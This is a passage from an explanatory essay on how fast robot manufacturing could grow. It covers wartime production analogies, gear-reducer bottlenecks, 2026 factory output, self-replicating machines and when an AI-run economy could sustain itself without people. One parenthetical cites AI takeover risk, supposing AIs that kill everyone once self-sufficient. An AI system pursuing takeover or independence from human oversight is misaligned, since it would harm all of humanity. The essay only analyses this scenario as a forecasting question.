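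Cotra also wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is cost, which mass production could reduce; otherwise, engineers still have something to invent. Even a great hand would have to keep working for thousands of hours, which only a long trial could show.

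## How fast factories could turn out robots

Suppose engineers solve these problems, and robots go on sale that can do most manual jobs for much less than a worker's wage. Buyers would want millions of them, but makers would have only thousands to sell, because robots can't be copied to a million places overnight like software. Someone has to cut the gears and assemble the joints of each one.

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast factories could turn out robots in their April 2026 study for Epoch AI. They assume that humans design, manage and staff the factories, and they leave out growth once robots do the building. They first look at how fast production has grown in the past, including during wars, and then at what a robot factory needs.

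### Growth so far

From 2022 to 2025, yearly output doubled about every 6 months for humanoids, 10 months for quadrupeds, 33 months for drones, 42 months for wheeled robots and 98 months for robot arms. A doubling time converts into a yearly growth factor like this:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Humanoid output therefore grew fourfold a year, quadruped output 2.3-fold, and the output of arms by only 9%.

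If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031, three times as many as quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They consider quadrupeds a better guide, because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers also sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest costs about $1,600.

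### What happened in wartime

None of these trends includes a demand shock, which is a jump in demand so sudden and urgent that money is barely a constraint. Wars are the best source of examples. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the last column divides the "after" figure by the "before" figure.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Speed-up |
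|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World output of first-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

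Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the highest and lowest rows. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government spending. The drone figure looks low for a war in which artisan workshops gave way to production of more than 2 million drones a year, probably because the figure covers the whole world.

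The speed-up multiplies the yearly growth factor, so its effect on output compounds. Quadruped output already grows 2.3-fold a year. A shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold (2.3 × 1.4) and 5.1-fold (2.3 × 2.2), doubling output about every five to seven months. Drones, wheeled robots and arms start from much slower growth, and Denain and Rivière expect their output to double every 10 to 16 months after a shock.

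For humanoids, they work through a scenario in which the shock comes at the end of 2027. By then they expect growth to have slowed to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, and output to have reached 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime growth would then give

low case: 200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

high case: 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year

They round this to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. The starting point looks realistic. DIGITIMES reports 16,000 humanoids for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 64,000 a year. Output would need to double only about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

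The wartime comparison could be wrong in either direction. A robot that can replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any weapon in the table, so manufacturers could spend more on removing each bottleneck. On the other hand, a robot company can't order a carmaker to build robots the way a wartime government can order one to build tanks.

### Building the factories

The second approach starts with how long it takes to build a factory. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière take six to nine months as the best case for a robot factory in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker there. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to 10 months.

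This difference matters more if countries block one another's robots. Recent American rules generally deny new models of foreign-made advanced robots the authorisation they need for import or sale, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). If the rules stay in force, American buyers may have to wait for American factories.

To estimate how much factory space the world would need, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, the American plant where Agility makes its humanoids. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would take

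10 million / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that this would take 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines.

RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on a target far above the plant's current output. But car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so the target output per square foot seems reasonable for a mature line. The staffing estimate looks more optimistic. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Even if they are wrong, China could find that many factory workers.

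### Why gears set the limit

A factory also needs parts, but robots would use only a tiny share of the world's output of most of them. A million humanoids, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the about 7 billion cameras that manufacturers make each year. The tightest limit comes from reducers, the gear units between a robot's motors and its joints.

An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force, while a knee has to move slowly and with a lot of it. A reducer with a ratio of N makes that exchange:

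joint speed = motor speed / N

joint torque = motor torque × N × efficiency

A motor that turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre could hold only about 200 grams at the end of a half-metre arm. A 50:1 reducer that is 80% efficient would slow the output to 60 turns a minute and raise the torque to 40 newton-metres, enough to hold about 8 kilograms.

Robots use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring, and makers use it for joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, suit wrists and fingers, where space is tight. They bend a thin, flexible gear in a controlled way (Global Times, *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand*, 2026).

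For each type, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output by the number that one fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | about 12 million | about 12 | 1 million |

A robot needs all three types, so the lowest ceiling limits world production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the 2025 output. Two types share that ceiling, so doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would not allow any more robots. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, when robot arms and other machines need them too. The next ceilings are 1.25 million humanoids a year for torque sensors and for high-resolution encoders (which measure joint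 angles), and 1.5 million for the screws that turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière say that reducer demand per robot could triple if many makers copied the complex hands of Tesla's Optimus. A robot with 22 reducers would then have 66. If the extra 44 were all strain wave reducers, today's output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Even that figure may be too high, because fingers need much smaller reducers than those most suppliers make.

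### How quickly could reducer supply grow?

Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about supply. Reducer makers don't need clean rooms, and they work to tolerances of micrometres, while chipmakers work to nanometres. Chinese firms are investing heavily and accepting lower margins than the Japanese companies that have long led the market. The Chinese firms can also test new designs quickly because their customers are often in the same industrial district. Denain and Rivière think output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

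Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company that sells complete joints, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. The million is the company's own forecast, made at a trade fair, and would be enough for perhaps 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. The wider market is growing more slowly. China's harmonic reducer market was worth about 3.8 billion yuan in 2025, and analysts expect it to grow 26% to 4.8 billion in 2026, Global Times reports. Quadrupling from 2026 to 2030 would take growth of 41% a year. Prices are probably falling, though, in which case the number of reducers is growing faster than their total value. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that Apex Dynamics, which makes planetary reducers, had double-digit profit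 growth in the first half of 2026, which is healthy for a gear maker but far short of a wartime boom.

### Epoch AI's range for 2030

Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, considering both factories and parts and again assuming a shock at the end of 2027.

| Form | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
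| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10–30 million that wartime growth would give because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production. To make more than 15 million, companies would probably also have to settle for robots with simple hands. Drone production can grow sooner because small workshops can assemble drones, as Ukraine showed, and because propellers, the main bottleneck, are much easier to make than precision gears.

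I would put most weight on the "plausible" column if the robots could do most manual work. The lower range requires little more growth in reducer supply than Denain and Rivière expect without any shock, and I would be surprised if nearly unlimited demand added so little.

### Todd's billion robots

Todd gets a far higher figure from the same starting point. In the Second World War, carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years, and Todd supposes that they could switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. Todd takes 80 kilograms as the weight of a robot and assumes that the converted plants would handle half as much mass as before:

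90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could reach that number in perhaps under five years. A billion is around 100 times Epoch AI's plausible range. Todd treats a possible speed-up from advanced AI as an addition to this estimate, so AI doesn't explain the gap.

The estimates differ partly because Todd allows five years and Denain and Rivière allow three. If output kept growing at the wartime rates of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, two more years would multiply it by 12 to 31, raising Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10 million to 60–300 million by the end of 2032. Such growth gets harder to sustain as the numbers rise, but a good part of the disagreement is about whether it would continue.

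Another part comes from measuring factory capacity by weight. Todd's numbers imply that a plant could make about nine robots in place of each car, but a robot, though light, has dozens of joints that someone has to assemble and test. Measured by floor area, a robot takes up about as much of a factory as a car does, so converting every car plant in the world would yield roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

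Tesla's plans support Todd's view on this point. Its old Model S and Model X line in Fremont, California, could make about 100,000 cars a year. Tesla designed the Optimus line that replaced it to make a million robots a year, or ten for each car. If Tesla reaches that rate, floor area will look like a poor guide to how many robots a factory can make.

Parts are the most serious problem for Todd's estimate. At six planetary reducers each, 840 million robots a year would need 5 billion reducers, about 1,700 times what the world makes now. Denain and Rivière count only the high-precision reducers that companies make today. Car suppliers could add to that supply, since they already cut enormous numbers of gears and an ordinary automatic gearbox contains several planetary sets. But a robot's joint can tolerate much less play between gear teeth than a gearbox can, and nobody has shown how quickly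 gearbox plants could meet that standard. Todd asks readers who know manufacturing whether the conversion is feasible, and says that some other part, such as a sensor, might be the bottleneck.

The calculation also assumes converting every car plant to make robots, which would leave no new cars for anyone to buy. The United States stopped civilian car production in 1942, but by government order. Todd gives a slower estimate in case car plants can't be used. If output doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years, or 14 years starting from the production rate of late 2026. Todd's billion is best read as a rough upper limit on what today's car industry could make, and Epoch AI's range is the better forecast for the first three years.

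### What factories made in 2026

Tesla is already trying the kind of conversion Todd describes. Lambert reports that it stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026, and that the replacement line was making several hundred Optimus robots a week in August, up from a few dozen a week in the second quarter. In all of 2025, Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). Managers want to pass 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and eventually reach 20,000 a week, which is the million a year the line was designed for.

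Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line by October, but that Elon Musk said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate. So the conversion has gone about as fast as Denain and Rivière would expect, but reaching the full rate looks likely to take much longer. Musk said that output depends on whichever of the robot's parts is in shortest supply, 易 reports, and the design is still changing. The robots Tesla builds now are not the version it plans to sell.

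In December Musk gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the likely date for large-scale production, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). If "large-scale" means 20,000 robots a week, and Tesla was making 400 a week in August 2026, output has to grow 50-fold in about 15 months, doubling every 11 or 12 weeks. This pace would be hard even with a finished design and reliable suppliers, although one new factory can grow faster than a whole wartime industry. Tesla has also started on a second line in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year, which is the top of Epoch AI's plausible range for the entire world in 2030.

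Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000, out of a world total of just over 22,000, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). AgiBot therefore shipped about 370 a week and Unitree about 270, so Tesla was probably building at a similar rate by August, though it kept most of its robots. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September, the company says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree had made about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

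The totals are much less certain than these figures suggest. For the same six months, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 but didn't disclose how it counted. If that total were right, companies other than AgiBot and Unitree would have shipped over 23,000, yet Counterpoint Research puts the third-largest maker at only about 1,100. The lower counts are more believable, unless the industry group used a much broader definition of a humanoid.

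Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026. That is about a tenth of what current reducer supply could support, so a lack of gears can't be holding the total down, even if some makers struggle to get particular parts. Not all makers lack factory space, either. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells to car factories, could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025 but sold 1,079 full-size ones that year, 廖 reports.

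### Who is buying them

Most current demand for humanoid robots is for research, display and data collection. More than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of those made that year went into real-world work. Even those were mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investments or ties between suppliers, according to Wang's *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026).

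Estimates of how humanoid robots were used in the first half of 2026 seem to conflict. Counterpoint Research attributes more than 60% of shipments to performance, research and data production, while Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic. The difference may mostly come from what counts as "commercial". In Counterpoint's breakdown, manufacturing, logistics and service work such as guiding visitors make up about 37%. Entertainment and performance make up another 33.6%, according to Counterpoint figures published by Gasgoo. If Smart Analytics Global counts renting out dancing robots as commercial, the industrial and commercial total would be about 70%. Even then, factories and warehouses took fewer than one humanoid in five.

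*China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes this as mass production outrunning proven demand. Demand for robots to collect data is unusual, because companies buy these robots to make later ones worth buying. If the training works, it could help set off the demand shock in Epoch AI's scenario. If it doesn't, the buyers will eventually have enough data or run out of money, and orders could fall quickly. In the Second World War, output dropped sharply as soon as governments stopped ordering.

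Market forecasters expect neither a collapse nor a shock. In April 2026 IDC predicted about 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and by October it had raised that to more than 750,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Smart Analytics Global predicts 500,000. Interact Analysis expects large-scale commercial use only after 2032, with just over 700,000 robots a year going into real work by 2035. Even IDC's higher forecast is only half the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a shock. The forecasters predict far fewer sales than factories could supply because they expect robots to remain too unreliable for most jobs.

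## What it means for robots to build robots

Epoch AI's forecasts assume that people staff the robot factories. Several companies now advertise plants where robots build robots, but that phrase is too loose to show whether the assumption will soon stop holding. It could describe a robot that carries boxes of screws to a human assembler, or an economy of machines that mine their own ore and need no people.

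Closure is the share of its own inputs that a production system can make. If a group of factories needs 1,000 tons of parts and materials to build another group like itself, and can make 900 of those tons, its closure is 90% by mass. Engineers can also measure closure by cost, number of parts or hours of labour, and the results can be very different. A 60-kilogram robot might contain 300 grams of chips. A system that made everything except the chips would have 99.5% closure by mass, but it could not produce a working robot on its own.

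### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study whether a machine could copy itself. According to a well-known argument, it couldn't, because it would need a full description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA report edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), explains how von Neumann's design avoids this problem. The machine has an arm and a memory tape, and it sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together. Once the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape only has to describe the body, because the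 machine can copy a tape without following the instructions on it. Living things seem to reproduce in much the same way.

This account was too informal to convince a determined sceptic. Von Neumann followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stan Ulam and moved the problem to a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and responds only to its four neighbours. Using this grid, he could show formally that a pattern can build a copy of itself.

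That answers the logical objection, but a real machine isn't surrounded by a ready supply of parts. Self-reproduction becomes trivial if the machine is given enough to start with. Freitas and Gilbreath's report gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Any claim that robots build robots therefore depends on what the robots receive ready-made.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

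In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara in California worked out what a machine would need to make its own parts. The team chose the Moon, where every imported kilogram is extremely expensive, and designed a 100-ton "seed" factory. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed was meant to make another 100 tons of its own components in a year. The team's rough estimates of the mass this would take ranged from 63 to 146 tons.

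The report's section on *Feasibility* divides closure into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can make all its own materials and parts, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it can control all the work. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but relied on human operators on Earth would lack information closure. Another test in that section is whether the system can make enough of each part, and fast enough. The robot industry can already make every type of reducer, for example, but only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

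Closing the gaps is hard because each missing part calls for a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Full closure extends to all the tools that make the parts, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires, on average, r new kinds that the system can't yet make. Each of those requires r more, so the total is

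1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

The designers end up with 2,000 kinds of part if r is 0.5, and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r stays at 1 or above, the list never ends. The NASA team expected it to end, because different machines use many of the same shafts, motors and wires. The world economy already shows that a finite set of machines, with people to run them, can make every machine in the set. But the team didn't know how small such a set could be.

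The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each ton of machinery, and found that the last few percent of closure required by far the most. The factory could get more than 90% of the material it needed from between 2 and 14 tons of soil. Full closure took 45 tons for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 tons for one that used 84, as American industry did. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to ship the last 5–10% from Earth. These imports, which engineers call "vitamins", include light items that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had also found that a lunar factory could get 90–96% of its mass locally, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

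On Earth there is even less reason for one factory to make everything, because a truck can deliver chips overnight. A robot company that made its own chips would waste a lot of money. If full closure comes, the economy as a whole will probably achieve it, with each factory depending on its suppliers as much as factories do now.

### Why one robot can't copy itself

When robots build robots, a network of factories, mines and power plants replicates, and the individual robot is only one of its products. One robot cuts gears, another assembles joints, and a third builds gear-cutting machines. None of them copies itself, yet together they can end up with more of every machine in the group. Freitas and Gilbreath's report mentions a common objection to self-replicating machines, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could ever build an assembly line. This is true, but the car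 doesn't have to build the line as long as something else in the network does.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that people sometimes call self-replicating, is a hard case. It can print many of its own plastic parts, but someone has to buy the motors and circuit boards and put the printer together. The network that makes RepRaps therefore includes that person and a chip plant.

It is hard to say where such a network stops. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier points out that the chips and power that support AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy, since someone also has to mine the ores and organise the transport. A fully closed network would need to automate both a chip plant and the small firm that makes one of its cleaning chemicals, but companies have a strong incentive to automate the plant and perhaps much less to automate the small firm.

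### A ladder from assembly to self-sufficiency

The table divides the path to full automation into six rungs.

| Rung | What robots do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with assembly | carry parts, load machines, do some of the fitting | most of the assembly |
| 2. All assembly | put the parts together and test the result | make the parts |
| 3. Components | make gears, motors, sensors and circuit boards | build the machines that make them |
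| 4. Machine tools | build lathes, presses and gear cutters | supply steel, power and chips |
| 5. Materials, energy and chips | mine, refine, generate power and make chips | repair odd faults, manage, design |
| 6. No human labour | everything | nothing |

The NASA team proposed to develop its factory in a similar order. A robot arm would first build a copy of itself from supplied parts. The copy would then have to build another, which the team called the fertility test. Later versions would start from metal bars and sheets, and the final one from ore. The team expected the step from supplied parts to bars and sheets to be much harder than anything before it, because the robot would also have to build the machines that shape the metal.

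Industries don't move through the stages of automation in order. Chip plants already need very few people for what they produce, while many humanoid makers still assemble robots partly by hand. A single plant can therefore be far more automated than the economy around it.

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for the top rung. An AI population is self-sufficient if, together with its chips, power plants and robots, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly dropped dead. (Cotra's interest in this comes partly from the risk of an AI takeover, since AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would be ending their own existence too.)

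The test is what would happen without people, regardless of who is working now. A power station with 50 human staff could pass if robots were ready to take over. An unstaffed one fails if it relies on a human repair crew 100 kilometres away. The robots must also already exist. An AI capable of running every mine and power plant would probably shut down when the grid failed if people had never built the robots it needed to do so. Because machines wear out and ores run low, the AI would also have to replace its own equipment and find new supplies. Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody knows whether it could manage without them.

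Weaker milestones can be defined by how many people an AI population needs and how skilled they must be. In one of Cotra's examples, the population needs only a thousand unskilled workers directed by AI. Lee agrees that AI could direct a society this way well before robots could do all the work, but thinks it would take something like tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions, and wants researchers to measure the number and track how fast it falls.

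In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra adds three thresholds that apply to any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess. Cotra says no major industry has reached even adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, combine harvesters would stand still and the harvest would fall by 100%. Farming without machines would also cut yields, perhaps by more than 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Self-sufficient AI requires at least adequacy in every industry that AI can't do without.

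### Robot factories in 2026

UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, started production on 12 September 2026 and is the best-known example of "robots building robots". Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that its Cruzr humanoids unstack, load and carry materials alongside human staff. Final assembly relies on other equipment, which *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists as collaborative arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator takes the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place, so people still do some of the assembly, and Liuzhou is at the first stage of robots building robots.

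UBTECH also advertises that the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes and make 10,000 a year. The two numbers are consistent, but only if the line stands idle most of the time:

10,000 robots × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 1,670 hours

That is about 208 eight-hour shifts, or roughly one shift per working day for a year. Running around the clock, the same line would make more than 50,000 a year. A plant that needed no people would have little reason to stop at night unless it ran out of parts or orders. Demand may well be the tighter limit. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. The line could make that many in about 19 shifts.

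At full speed, the plant would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot would take longer than that to build, with many on the line at once. Each one then spends more than four hours in testing, so at least 24 would be on test at any moment.

XPeng makes a stronger claim about assembly. The carmaker opened its line for the IRON humanoid on 8 September and says it has automated more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that the first IRON walked off the line after automated final assembly. Eastmoney's *小鹏机器人将于2027年1月正式量产* (2026) reports that in November XPeng called its assembly line fully automatic, with more than 600 AI inspection checks. If that holds up in mass production, XPeng will be close to the second rung. But mass production has already slipped from the end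 of 2026 to January 2027, and one robot at a launch event is weak evidence of how the line will perform at volume. The IRONs don't seem to build anything themselves. XPeng plans to have them greet customers and guide visitors, so the machines on the line are probably conventional factory automation.

Agile Robots, a German company, is more open about what its robots can't do. At its Munich factory, robots assemble other robots, including the company's own humanoid, but people still assemble the hands and do the final assembly, according to *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026). It makes sense that hands are among the last parts to automate, because assembling one means handling tiny gears and thin cables, and robots lack the dexterity for that.

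The plants that have gone furthest in using robots to build robots are much older and rely little on modern AI. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used its own arms to build more arms near Mount Fuji since about 2001, reportedly at a rate of around 50 a day and for up to 30 days without anyone present. It also makes motors and some machine tools, so it has automated more of the supply chain than any of the humanoid plants. Stored programs suit most of this work because FANUC controls the design and position of every part. But people still restock materials and repair what breaks, and FANUC buys its steel and chips from other companies. After 25 years, its output still depends on how many arms customers order.

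### Why the last few percent matter most

A simple model shows what partial automation is worth. Suppose that human hours are the only limit on production, and count every hour that goes into a robot, from the mine to the final test. If robots take over a share c of those hours, people do the remaining 1 − c, and output per human hour rises by a factor of

gain = 1 / (1 − c)

| Share done by robots | Human hours per robot, starting from 1,000 | Output per human hour |
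|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 | 10 times |
| 99% | 10 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 0 | no longer limited by labour |

Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as does going from zero to 90%. Each further tenfold gain requires automating a tenth as many hours as the one before. Small errors in measuring c therefore matter a great deal when c is close to 100%. A company that believes it has reached 99% but is at 98% will get half the output it expects.

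The automated share, c, has to be measured across the whole supply network. XPeng's 80% covers only the core processes on one company's line. If it applied to all the labour in a robot, it would mean a fivefold gain. But if those processes accounted for a tenth of the total labour, c would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and the gain would be only about 9%. Even a highly automated final assembly line can leave nearly all the work to people at the suppliers.

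The model is too optimistic in assuming that anyone can do any of the remaining work from anywhere. Lee thinks many of the remaining tasks will be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of work its robots can't do, that person has to be at that mine. If 1,000 mines each needed a person for one five-minute job a day, the work would add up to about 83 hours a day, which ten or eleven full-time workers could do if the mines were next to each other. If the mines were far apart, each would need its own person nearby. This helps explain why Lee doubts that a few thousand people could ever be enough.

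Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand the whole system. With people doing only the remaining 1–5% of the work, output per worker would be 20 to 100 times as high. An economy could therefore grow enormously without ever becoming self-sufficient. Even at 99.9% automation, when each worker produces a thousand times as much, production stops if the people leave and the remaining work is essential. With a fixed workforce, growth would also stop once everyone was busy with the remaining tasks, which at 99% automation happens after fewer than seven doublings of output.

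### If every chip worker vanished

Chip plants still need people for their unwritten know-how, which Lee calls tacit knowledge. To show how much depends on it, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because the people lost would include thousands in Taiwan who know the quirks of particular machines.

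Small gaps in knowledge add up quickly in chipmaking, just as small error rates do in a robot's long chores. An advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps. If one failed step ruins the chip, getting each step right 99.9% of the time yields only about 37% working chips. A new crew that gets each step right 99% of the time would produce almost none.

Cotra again replies that AI could learn this knowledge through training and experiments, and expects the automation to happen while the workers are still there. That timing matters a lot because in Lee's scenario nobody has prepared for the workers to leave. Lee allows that by then some AI might already have the information the others need.

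The United States once had to recover lost manufacturing knowledge of this kind. In the 2000s it needed more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. Few records remained, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the old process, but the result didn't work properly. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. Recovering the process took years, which supports Lee's point that documents aren't enough. But engineers did recover it through experiments, as Cotra would predict, and they learned that the impurity mattered, which the original workers hadn't known.

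Chip plants keep far better records than a 1980s weapons factory did. Their machines log settings and measurements for every wafer (the silicon disc that holds the chips), so an AI could learn many of the quirks Lee has in mind from data. Repairs are harder to learn from logs, which may show that a pump stopped vibrating after a technician's visit but not what the technician did. Experiments are also slow, because a wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced plant. An AI could run many trials at once, but it couldn't make any single wafer finish much sooner.

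Lee is probably right about a sudden disappearance today, though recovery seems more likely to take years than decades if the rest of the world made it a priority. His argument is much weaker if AI has already run the plants for some time with people standing by. A chipmaker could test this by keeping its staff out of one plant for as long as possible and recording every problem that forced them to go back in. FANUC's arms can reportedly run for 30 days without staff. If chip plants got steadily closer to that figure, it would be good evidence that machines were learning to do work that had depended on the workers' tacit knowledge.

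## How fast self-building robots could multiply

Suppose machines could do all the work of making robots, from mining to chip manufacturing. How fast the robots multiplied would then depend mainly on how long this supply chain took to build a copy of itself. If that took one year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years, compared with two million if it took ten years.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give the best-known account of such an industrial explosion in a May 2025 research note from Forethought. They expect it to begin after AI starts speeding up its own research, and to go more slowly than that process, because robots can't be copied like software.

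### From human hands to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and headsets and plans the work of whole factories. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers and build more machines. The third is nanotechnology, in which machines too small to see assemble a wide range of objects. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per gram for taking in material. Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind, so this stage is by far the most speculative.

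Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies that found the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from similar comparisons between firms. The third is based on the assumption that office workers who lose their jobs to AI take up manual work.

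A tenfold gain looks too high. Most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so the number of manual workers can't double globally. Top firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so the estimate counts some of the same advantage twice. They also own good machines, which an earpiece can't supply. With factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.3, the gain would be about fourfold. Even that would require more materials, such as four times as many bricks for bricklayers.

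### Two estimates of the first doubling

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

The first method asks how long factories take to produce their own value:

doubling time = value of capital / value added per year = $5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

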